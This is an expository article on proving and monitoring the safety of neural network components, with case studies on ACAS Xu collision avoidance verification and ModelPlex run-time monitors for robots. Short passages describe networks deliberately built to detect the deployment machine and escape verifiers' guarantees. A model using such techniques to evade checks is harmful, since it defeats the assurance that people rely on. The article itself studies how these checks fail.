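# Design-time proof and run-time checking of safety-critical AI components, and what each adds to the evidence for safety

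## What proof, run-time checks and operating experience can each show

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do great damage, such as a flight control system, surgical robot, reactor protection system or self-driving car. Many such systems now contain a learned component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data. The network may find pedestrians in a camera image, steer, or choose between manoeuvres. Nobody writes out the rules it follows, so engineers can't check it against them line by line. It can also be wrong while its output scores indicate high confidence. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, list these problems among the reasons why the usual safety measures before deployment often fall short.

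Evidence about the safety of such a system has three sources. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of the system has a stated property for every input or behaviour the model allows. Run-time checks examine the real system while it operates and may override it. Operational evidence is the record of successes and failures in real use, or in tests that represent real use.

### A question about every input

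A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as pixel values or distances and speeds, and outputs other numbers. Its layers compute weighted sums and apply a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Testing evaluates the network at chosen points. Verification asks about a whole region D of inputs at once. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write the question as

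for all x in D: f(x) ≥ 0,

where f is the network with an extra layer that turns the property of interest into quantities that must not be negative. For an image classifier, D might hold every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most some small amount per pixel, and f would be the lead of the right label over each rival. For a controller, D might hold every combination of speed and distance at which a crash is near, and the property might be that the network never commands acceleration.

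A verifier returns true, false or unknown. It is sound if the property holds whenever it returns true, and complete if it returns true whenever the property holds. Some methods for ReLU networks are described as both sound and complete, but the problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Many practical tools are therefore sound but not fully complete.

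The cheapest sound method, interval arithmetic, shows what giving up completeness costs. It replaces each number in the computation by a range that certainly contains it, and pushes the ranges through the network. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden units that both compute ReLU(x), and an output that subtracts one from the other:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

For every x, the two hidden units are equal, so their difference y is 0. Interval arithmetic gives each hidden unit the range [0, 1]. The difference between two numbers in that range can be anything from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1, so the method concludes that y lies in [−1, 1]. That is correct but nearly useless. A verifier using this method must answer "unknown" when asked to prove that y never exceeds 0.5, although the property is true. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) uses a similar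 example, x + (−x), and explains that the calculation keeps the range of each term but loses the fact that both terms come from the same x.

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) combines two ways to tighten these bounds. The first is to carry formulas along with the ranges. On [0, 1] both hidden units equal x, so their difference is x − x, which is 0. The second is to divide the input region. On [0, ½] and on [½, 1], plain intervals each give [−½, ½], which is enough to prove y ≤ 0.5. Dividing the region into k pieces gives [−1/k, 1/k], so more work gives a tighter bound, but dividing each of d inputs into k parts makes k^d pieces. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) explains that the looseness also compounds in deep networks, since each layer starts from the inflated ranges of the last. Better training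 cannot always make plain intervals sufficient. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that, for a certain one-dimensional dataset of three points, no ReLU network of any shape can be completely proved robust by this method.

So "unknown" may reflect a fault in the network or only a weakness in the tool. The scoring in the annual competition for network verifiers reflects this. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a genuine counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), still call neural network verification an open problem.

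A proof about the network alone also does not show that the vehicle will never crash. The network's output moves the vehicle, and the vehicle's new position affects the network's next input. The closed loop is the network, the vehicle and its surroundings, interacting in this cycle. To prove that the vehicle never crashes, engineers need a mathematical model of the brakes, tyres, wind and other traffic as well as of the network.

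### Monitors, enforcement and fallbacks

A run-time monitor is software that checks a system's inputs, outputs or state against a stated condition during operation. It may only raise an alarm. Enforcement means changing or replacing an action so that the condition keeps holding. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) survey enforcement in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*. A fallback is a simpler action or controller that takes over when the monitor rejects the main one. Run-time assurance is an architecture in which a monitor and a fallback guard a component that is not fully verified.

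The classic version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In a later paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they cannot verify and a slow one that they can. They wrap the fast program in a small verified object that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or alter them. The object then checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the fast program fails this check or exceeds a set time limit, the slow one sorts the list instead. The output is then correct whatever faults the fast program contains.

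Control is harder to check because often no one can tell whether a steering command is "correct". Sha's system instead accepts a command, even an odd-looking one, if the resulting state would stay within the simple controller's stability margin, and rejects it if the state might fall outside. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on Boeing 747 control laws with more than 25 years of use. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope that the secondary one can handle.

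This design is attractive for learned components because the network can be as large and opaque as its designers like. But according to Sha, designers still need to verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the switching software, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly under the faults they assumed.

A monitor also cannot check what no sensor measures. Ferreira and colleagues describe a factory robot that must not hit people. Its monitor compares the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects, which works because the laser directly measures the distance that the requirement depends on. A car, however, should stop for a pedestrian but perhaps only slow a little for a moving vehicle. The laser cannot tell them apart, and stopping for everything would make the car useless. Camera images contain the information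 needed to distinguish them, but extracting it takes another learned component, the same kind of component that the monitor was meant to check. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), written by participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop, makes the general point that there is usually no ground truth to compare with during operation. Any figure for a monitor's coverage, the share of hazardous situations it detects, therefore needs its own evidence.

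A run-time monitor must also intervene early enough to prevent harm. Könighofer and colleagues observe that much of the work on enforcement for conventional software intervenes only when the system is about to violate a rule, which may be too late for a physical system. For example, a vehicle at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop, and a half-second delay adds 5 more. A monitor that triggers 12 metres from the obstacle therefore detects the danger too late to prevent a crash. Triggering at 16 metres would prevent it, provided the road gives the tyres enough grip to brake at that rate.

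The fallback also has to be safe when it starts from the state the system is in at takeover. Stopping is a decent fallback for a slow warehouse robot but a poor one for a car in the fast lane of a motorway, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

### Between the proof and the world

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, name two problems with proofs. The first is that people and proof software make mistakes, though Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to greatly reduce these. They considered the second problem more fundamental. A proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, and that description can differ from the product in the real world.

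A proof can be valid even if the specification is wrong. For example, engineers might prove that a robot never touches a detected obstacle, but the robot could still walk through a glass door that its sensors do not register. A monitor that checks the same condition would not raise an alarm either. Only an independently derived check, or the record of damage and near misses, will reveal the error.

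The model used in the proof may be wrong. For example, it may set braking at 5 metres per second squared when a wet floor allows only 3. Run-time checks are most useful here because a monitor can compare the measured motion with the motion the model predicts and report any discrepancy. It can do this only for quantities that sensors measure, and only in situations that occur in operation.

The implementation may differ from the model that was verified. Verifiers usually assume exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, where rounding can make the result depend on the order of operations. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which in double precision with rounding downwards comes to 0 if evaluated from left to right and 1 if the subtraction is done first. They built networks that detect such differences between machines and change their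 behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed networks' behaviour. Because these networks were deliberately sabotaged, the result is better evidence of the risk from untrusted suppliers than of how often ordinary rounding causes harm. Ordinary rounding does make verdicts close to a boundary less certain, however. Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for counterexamples that count as violations on one numerical implementation but not on another. A monitor that checks the running program's outputs catches a violation whatever its cause, provided that the monitor's own code is sound.

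How much do these gaps cost? Littlewood and Strigini recommend giving the assumptions a probability of their own. Let A stand for "the assumptions hold on this occasion". If one supposes, to be careful, that the system fails whenever they do not, then

P(failure) ≤ P(failure given A) × P(A) + (1 − P(A)).

A flawless proof makes the first term zero and leaves 1 − P(A). If the world differs from the model on one occasion in 10,000, the proof alone cannot support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000. A monitor can improve on this if it detects the difference while a safe fallback still exists. There is little data for estimating such figures. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that nobody collects evidence on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

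### What a clean record is worth

Operational evidence avoids these gaps because it comes from the real product in real use. Its value depends on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in use. The related term "operational design domain" means the conditions in which designers intend the system to work, such as dry motorways by day. A thousand faultless hours on an empty motorway are weak evidence that a system is safe in a city. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini argue that reliability is a property of a product in a particular environment, and that test cases must be statistically representative of use before anyone draws conclusions from them.

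Suppose the tests are representative. For a system that acts only when called upon, such as an emergency shutdown, the natural measure is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it must act. Call it p, and assume that demands are independent. The chance of n demands without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% classical confidence that the pfd is below p, testers need n so large that a system as bad as p would get through with a chance of at most 5%:

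(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. A pfd of 10⁻⁴ takes some 30,000 demands without a failure. If one failure occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 4.7/p, and that is for an unchanged system. Once engineers repair the fault they have a new system, and the repair may have introduced a fault of its own.

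For a system in continuous use, testing is measured in hours instead of demands, and the number of failure-free hours needed is about 3 divided by the hourly failure rate. The long-standing requirement in civil aviation is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions an hour. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 0.1 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Demonstrating the rate by testing would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is some 340,000 years for a single unit or 340 years for a thousand units running day and night.

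Classical confidence describes how often a bad system would pass the test. Littlewood and Strigini preferred the Bayesian approach, which starts with a prior confidence, the probability given to a safety claim before the operational evidence, and updates it to a posterior confidence. They derive that, for an observer who begins in a particular kind of complete ignorance, the chance of surviving a further t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). This chance is one half when t equals t₀, so an ignorant observer who wants a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours must first see 10⁹ hours without failure. Strong prior belief shortens the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. In another of their examples, someone who wants a median of 10⁶ hours and will test for only 10³ must essentially believe in the 10⁶ from the outset.

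Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). For a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, they found that the expected test time was over a million years on one unit, or 114 years on 10,000 units. They spend much of the paper ruling out alternatives, including statistical models that extrapolate from the removal of successive bugs. For one program, such a model called for removing 23 bugs, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

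Redundancy can support a claim of a much lower failure rate only if the redundant versions fail independently. If three versions of a program each fail once in a million executions and the system uses the majority result, its failure rate would be about 3 × 10⁻¹² per execution if the failures were independent, or roughly 10⁻⁸ an hour at one execution a second. Without independence, the hourly rate could be anywhere between zero and about 10⁻². Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence predicts. Establishing independence at the required level would take as much testing as the original claim.

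The same arithmetic applies to run-time assurance. If the main controller makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the target is 10⁻⁹ an hour, the monitor and fallback may miss only one such error in 100,000. By the 3/p rule, showing this requires them to handle about 300,000 representative dangerous errors without a miss. That is far less testing than 3 billion hours if testers can produce the errors in a faithful simulation, but it is still a lot of evidence to gather about rare events.

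The limit on what testing can show varies from system to system. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month needs only about 16 days of testing if each input can be tested in a tenth of a second, although few real-time systems are like that. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini rejected the hard limits that others had read into their earlier paper, and granted that cheap computing now allows much longer simulated tests. The question then becomes whether the test equipment and the rule for deciding what counts as a failure can be trusted.

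In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini suggested getting around the limit by arranging the software's surroundings so that nobody depends on it being ultra-reliable. They cited British nuclear guidance that allowed no claim of a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. Butler and Finelli concluded the same year that experiment cannot decide between redundancy and formal verification for ultra-reliable systems, and that the choice has to rest on extrapolation or non-experimental reasoning.

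Proof is reasoning of that kind. Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that it might one day give practically complete assurance for some small, well-understood problems, but that it could not yet do so for any. By 2011 they were treating good practice, including proof that bugs are absent, as evidence for perfection (the absence of any fault that could ever cause a failure) and no longer for a particular failure rate. Later researchers use such prior knowledge in conservative Bayesian inference, which reports the lowest posterior confidence given by any prior consistent with that knowledge. The mathematics for combining proof with a clean record therefore exists, but each system needs its own assessment of whether a proof about a learned component, with its gaps and with monitors covering some of them, can supply confidence that testing cannot reach.

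## Aircraft collision avoidance: a verified network with a lookup table behind it

Large airliners carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing a family of successors called ACAS X. The version for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, can also advise turns, and researchers have made its turning logic a standard test case for proofs about neural networks.

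Once a second, the turning logic takes in seven quantities: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It then issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no manoeuvre is needed. Weak left and weak right mean a turn of 1.5 degrees a second, and strong left and strong right mean 3 degrees a second.

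The original logic is a set of lookup tables. The designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with stated probabilities and costs, and computed the expected cost of every advisory at every point of a grid. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and picks the advisory with the lowest expected cost. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five such tables, one for each previous advisory. Each covers nearly 90 million situations and takes up 944 MB, for a total of about 4.7 GB. A current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

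Neural networks can approximate the tables in far less space. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on an early prototype in which 45 networks, together smaller than 3 MB, replaced a table of more than 2 GB. Each network covers one previous advisory and one of nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. It takes the other five quantities as inputs, has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total, and outputs a score for each advisory. The advisory with the lowest score is the best.

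### Splitting a network into linear cases

Developers had already tested the collision avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues pointed out that such tests cannot rule out a bad advisory somewhere in a continuous input space. Their verifier, Reluplex, proves a property by showing that no input violates it.

Reluplex represents each hidden unit by two variables, the weighted sum b that enters it and the output f that leaves it. The weighted sums are linear equations, and the opposite of the property puts limits on the network's inputs and outputs. If that were all, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, could decide whether a solution exists. But each unit must also satisfy f = max(0, b), which has two linear cases:

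active: b ≥ 0 and f = b

inactive: b ≤ 0 and f = 0.

Trying every combination of active and inactive cases for 300 units would mean solving 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, linear problems. Reluplex therefore delays splitting units into cases. It starts from trial values, corrects any that break their limits, and then corrects any input-output pair that breaks the ReLU rule. It examines a unit's active and inactive cases separately only after correcting that unit's pair five times. It also keeps recalculating the limits on the other variables, which can fix other units as active or inactive without a split.

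Engineers might want to prove that a network computing y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1, never reaches 1.5. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding these limits shows only that y is at most 2. The engineers can complete the proof by splitting the first unit into two cases. If it is active, x is at least 0, so the second unit is inactive and y = x. If it is inactive, x is at most 0 and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, so the property holds, and the engineers did not need to split the second unit. On the real collision avoidance networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units determined whether each of the others was active.

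They tried ten properties. The table gives seven of them, with the total computing time.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold | 45 | proved on 41, timeout on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| 2. Similar situation: clear of conflict is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 hours |
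| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead, in two kinds of situation: never clear of conflict | 42 each | proved on all | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

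The other three properties each concerned one network, and Reluplex proved them in between 5.5 and 50 hours.

Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. The property was at fault because it did not describe what the designers wanted.

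Verifiers are now much faster. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists solution times of roughly 1 to 30 seconds per tool for a run of nearly twenty problems on these networks. The networks were still among the benchmarks in the 2026 competition, whose rules, as described by Ladner and colleagues, cap the combined time allowance for a whole benchmark at six hours. Part of the gain comes from hardware. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a graphics processor to compute linear bounds on the units' values, and splits cases to tighten them. For networks this small, the choice of property now limits what a proof can establish more than computing time does.

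### Using the table where the network fails

The ten properties cover only a few situations and do not reliably describe the tables. Boniol and colleagues checked them on the tables. Property 8, which the network violated, holds on the corresponding table, so compression seems to have introduced the error. Property 5, which Reluplex proved on one network, fails on two of the five tables. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only one of the 45 networks and so establishes little about the whole system. Properties 1, 2 and 7 also fail on some tables, although the comparison is loose for properties 1 and 2, because they concern scores and the checking method keeps only the chosen advisory.

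Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the networks with the tables point by point. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of situations where the table's advisory is "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it is a turn. Some of the mismatch may reflect different versions of the tables, because the networks come from an early prototype. Overall accuracy is still a poor guide, because most of the input space consists of situations that need no manoeuvre.

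Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, used the lookup table as the specification for the network. They divided the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points in the table. For each box, a verifier works out which advisories the network could give anywhere inside. The box passes if the table gives each of those advisories for at least one corner. In about 87% of boxes, all the corners have the same advisory, so the network must give that advisory throughout the box. If some corners have "clear of conflict" and others have "weak left", the network may give either.

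A fast bounding tool that is sound but incomplete checks every box first, and slower exact tools then check the boxes it leaves undecided. Boxes that fail go on a list with their part of the lookup table. In flight, a small module checks whether the current situation falls in a listed box. If it does, the table supplies the advisory. Otherwise, the network does.

This check is easier to trust than most run-time monitors because it only looks up the current input in a list of boxes and does not have to detect danger. If the verifier and the lookup code are correct, the list includes every box in the modelled input space where the network might depart from the table. The check cannot detect a wrong sensor reading, which would lead it to the wrong box.

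With both aircraft at fixed speeds, there are 304,000 boxes. Pagetti (2023), in *CertifAI*, reports that the original Reluplex networks passed on 84% of them and that networks trained in three other ways passed on 90% to 94%, which leaves the table to cover the remaining 6% to 16%. When the speeds vary as well, there are 36.8 million boxes, and two of the newer kinds of network passed on about 93% of them, after 3 and 29 days of computation. These percentages are shares of the input space, not of flying time. Damour and colleagues found that the boxes that needed the slower tools lay mostly where ACAS Xu advises a manoeuvre, so the table may well supply a larger share of the advisories that matter.

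The amount of memory saved is less certain. Christensen and colleagues report that the earlier hybrid uses 122 MB for its networks and 162 kB for an extract of the table, or 218 MB and 39 kB with another network shape. Compared with tables of 4 GB, that saves about 95% to 97%. However, the figures for the networks look too high. Boniol and colleagues estimate 53 kB for one network with six hidden layers of 50 units, so 122 MB could hold more than 2,000 of them. If the networks take up only a few megabytes, the saving in the fixed-speed case is over 99%.

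The list of failed boxes grows quickly when speeds vary. Damour and colleagues allow 24 bytes to store the limits of a three-dimensional box, which implies 40 bytes for a five-dimensional one. At 93% agreement, about 2.4 million boxes fail, and storing their limits alone would take about 97 MB for just one value of the time to loss of vertical separation. A practical version would need more accurate networks or a more compact list.

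Christensen and colleagues built a simpler version for two open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They ran each network on every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong. Because the grid is finite, this exhaustive test amounts to a proof. Their best networks were right on at least 97% of points, and the combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the tables for turns and more than 10 times smaller for climbs and descents. The guarantee applies only at the grid points, but it carries over to flight if the system rounds its measurements to the grid before using the network. Damour's boxes also cover the values between grid points.

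Compressing the tables may not require networks. Boniol and colleagues converted each table into a binary decision diagram, a decision tree that stores repeated branches only once. The diagram gives exactly the table's advisory at every grid point and needs 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table. It leaves out the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to combine advice about several intruders. The proof behind the hybrid also covers only advisories, so it does not show that the network's scores are right. For a single intruder, the exact diagram looks like the better choice on this evidence.

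### From one advisory to a whole encounter

The ten properties and the comparison with the table apply to single advisories, not to the closed loop of networks and aircraft. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this closed loop under the favourable assumptions of perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight.

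The method divides the possible situations into small cells and starts with those in which the aircraft have collided. It then steps back in time, keeping the cells from which the networks' advisories could lead to a collision. If no cells remain before the search reaches a normal starting position, the system is safe. If the search does reach one, the danger may be real or may result from the cells being too coarse, so the method makes them smaller until it either proves safety or finds a real unsafe encounter.

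Bak and Tran found genuine unsafe encounters. In part of one, an intruder closes in from almost directly behind. The distance falls from about 4,200 to 1,800 feet over eleven seconds, while the networks advise a weak right turn and then a strong one. The analysis made favourable assumptions, so sensor errors or slow responses cannot explain the result. Reluplex had proved that 42 of these networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead in the situations tested. Those proofs can be correct and still leave such an encounter possible.

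The hybrid would correct an unsafe encounter only if it came from the network departing from the table, because it would reproduce any unsafe encounter that the table itself caused.

Rounding errors also limit the proofs. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and resets its equations if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to find inputs to an already trained network that disproved robustness claims made by a supposedly complete verifier. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. The attack on the trained network is more worrying, because nobody had built that network to deceive a verifier. Neither attack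 shows that any particular ACAS Xu proof is false.

The competition's rules for borderline counterexamples deal with the same kind of error. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other "refuted" it. Ladner and colleagues explain that in 2026 a counterexample had to meet the limits exactly to overturn another tool's proof.

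In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) address the closed-loop problem by deriving the property the network must satisfy from a proof about the moving aircraft. The proof uses a logic for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, and it establishes which actions are safe in each situation. The network must always choose one of these actions. If a network verifier proves that it does, then within the model the closed loop is safe for unlimited time.

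A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose an intruder flying level, 300 feet above a drone, will pass over it in 20 seconds. The drone can climb at a constant rate of v feet per second, and the two must be at least 100 feet apart vertically when they pass. The safe rates satisfy

|300 − 20v| ≥ 100, so v ≤ 10 or v ≥ 20.

The network must therefore never choose a rate between 10 and 20 feet per second in this situation. A full proof must also show that a safe choice will still exist at every later decision.

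The general condition is |h − vt| ≥ 100, where h is the height difference, v the vertical speed and t the time. Efficient network verifiers accept only linear conditions, and this one multiplies v by t. Teuber and colleagues therefore added a method that breaks such questions into linear ones without losing soundness or completeness. They applied it to networks for vertical collision avoidance, proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios, and mapped the regions with counterexamples in others. This work is a better basis for confidence than the ten properties, because the property they checked follows from the goal of avoiding a collision.

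Such proofs also hold only for some starting positions. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) identifies the positions from which ACAS X advice is safe under stated assumptions about how the aircraft move. From other positions no advice can help, for example when two aircraft meet head-on at the same height with too little time to turn or climb.

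### Simulated encounters and flight tests

Simulation can include the sensor noise and imperfect responses that these proofs leave out. Collision alerts are too rare for ordinary traffic to supply many examples, so engineers use an encounter model, which generates large numbers of random encounters. SESAR JU, the European partnership for air traffic management research, describes using such a model to assess ACAS Xa, the version for crewed aircraft, on the equivalent of several years of radar data. These simulations estimate how often the system fails, which a proof of a network property does not. If 1.5 million independent encounters all ended safely, the 3/p rule would support a failure probability below about 2 in a million per encounter, but only for traffic that resembles the model.

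NASA has demonstrated ACAS Xu in flight on its Ikhana drone. Flight tests use real sensors, delays and aircraft, so they can expose errors in the models that both proof and simulation rely on. But staged encounters are expensive, and 30 of them without a failure would support only the claim that the failure probability is below about 10%.

If a compressed system gives the same advisories as the table, the simulations and flights already completed with the table also count as evidence for it. Developers have flight-tested the table version of ACAS sXu, a related system for small drones, and planned to flight-test a network version. The table's results are weaker evidence for Damour's hybrid in boxes whose corners have different advisories, because there the network may choose a different advisory from the table. Damour and colleagues also developed simulation tests that compare the network-based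 design with the table over whole encounters. The check module and the timing of the new software still need their own tests, because the table's results provide no evidence about them.

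## Ground robots: monitors derived from a proof

The closed-loop proofs for ACAS X hold only if the aircraft move as the model assumes, and any proof about a moving robot has the same limit. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) describe ModelPlex, a method for checking that assumption while the robot operates. It derives a formula from a finished safety proof and uses it in every control cycle to compare the robot's measurements and commands with the model. The proof covers the real robot while the formula holds, and a fallback takes over if the formula fails.

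### A braking vehicle as a program

Suppose a vehicle is moving at 10 metres per second towards a fixed obstacle. Its controller makes a new decision at least every 0.1 seconds, and can either accelerate at 2 m/s² or brake at 5 m/s². If it accelerates now, it may have to wait 0.1 seconds before it can brake, so it needs room for both:

accelerating: 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 m

braking from 10.2 m/s: 10.2² / (2 × 5) ≈ 10.40 m

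The total is about 11.4 metres. Braking immediately would take only 10.

A hybrid program is a notation for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. Leaving out the option of standing still, the vehicle's program is

α = (a := −5 ∪ (?gap > D(v); a := 2)); t := 0; {gap′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ 0.1}.

The symbol ∪ means the controller may freely choose to brake or accelerate. The question mark is a test that allows acceleration only if the gap exceeds the safe distance D(v), about 11.4 metres at 10 m/s. The part in braces describes the motion, in which the gap shrinks at speed v and the speed changes at rate a, for at most 0.1 seconds and without the vehicle reversing. Because the program leaves the choice open, a proof about it covers every controller that keeps to these options, including a neural network.

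Differential dynamic logic, which Teuber and colleagues used for collision avoidance, makes statements about such programs. [α]P means that P holds after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩P means that it holds after at least one run. An asterisk means that the program may repeat any number of times. The safety claim for the vehicle is

gap > v²/10 → [α*] gap > 0.

If the vehicle starts farther from the obstacle than its braking distance, it never hits the obstacle. The proof uses this starting condition as an invariant, a statement that stays true from cycle to cycle. Braking preserves it because the gap and the braking distance shrink by the same amount, and accelerating preserves it because the vehicle accelerates only when the test passes.

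### From the proof to three checks

Mitsch and Platzer explain why monitoring only the invariant is unsafe. Suppose the gap is 10.5 metres and the controller decides to accelerate. The invariant still holds, because the braking distance is 10 metres. A tenth of a second later, the gap is 9.49 metres and the braking distance is 10.40 metres, so a crash is unavoidable.

ModelPlex instead checks whether at least one run of the model leads from the previous measurements to the current ones. In the logic, this is ⟨α⟩ followed by a statement that the variables now equal the new measurements. The robot can't evaluate this formula quickly because it contains free choices and differential equations. The theorem prover KeYmaera X therefore simplifies it in advance until only arithmetic about the old and new values remains. The result is the monitor. In each cycle, the robot inserts its measurements,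 which completes the proof for that step. The monitor for one ground robot's decisions contains 108 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators.

Mitsch and Platzer evaluate the monitor with interval arithmetic, so rounding can cause a false alarm but can't hide a violation.

ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor:

- **The controller monitor** checks each command before it reaches the motors. With a gap of 10.5 metres it rejects acceleration and brakes instead, and the vehicle stops with half a metre to spare.
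- **The model monitor** compares the measured motion with the model. After 0.1 seconds of braking from 10.2 m/s, the speed should be 9.7 m/s. If a wet road allows braking of only 3 m/s², it is 9.9, and the check fails.
- **The prediction monitor** checks whether a command will keep the vehicle safe until the next cycle even if the motion deviates from the model by a stated amount. Suppose the gap is 11.5 metres and the motors may accelerate the vehicle at 3 m/s² instead of 2. The controller monitor accepts acceleration, because 11.5 is more than 11.4. But the vehicle could end the cycle with a gap of 10.49 metres and a braking distance of 10.61, so the prediction monitor rejects the command.

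The arrangement resembles Sha's Simplex architecture. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex differs by deriving its monitors from the verified model, proving them correct, and checking the physical behaviour as well as the controller.

### What the theorems guarantee

Under the main theorem, the latest measured state is safe if the model has a safety proof, the first measured state meets the proof's starting condition, and every pair of consecutive measurements passes the model monitor. Each passed check means that the model could have made the same step, so the whole sequence of measurements is a possible run of the model, and the proof covers every possible run. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to a set of distance rules for self-driving cars, describes each new state as inheriting the safety proof from the previous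 one.

The guarantees that remain after a failure depend on which check failed. If the controller monitor rejects a command, the vehicle instead carries out a fallback action that the proof already covers, so the safety guarantee still holds.

A failed model monitor is more serious, because the real motion has departed from the model. The vehicle is still safe at that moment if the prediction monitor passed in the previous cycle and the deviation stayed within its stated bound. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that the fallback is only a best effort without such a bound, and that nothing is guaranteed about the motion between measurements.

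The wet road shows how little a prompt alarm may achieve. Suppose the gap is just over 11.4 metres and the vehicle accelerates for one cycle, as the proof allows. It then brakes, but at only 3 m/s². From the original position it needed

1.01 + 10.2² / (2 × 3) ≈ 18.4 m.

The model monitor detects the weak braking after a tenth of a second, but the vehicle is already braking as hard as it can and hits the obstacle at about 6.5 m/s. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that a violation would be recoverable in the model if the fallback stepped in when the violation began. Here the road was wet all along, but this showed in the speed measurements only once the vehicle braked.

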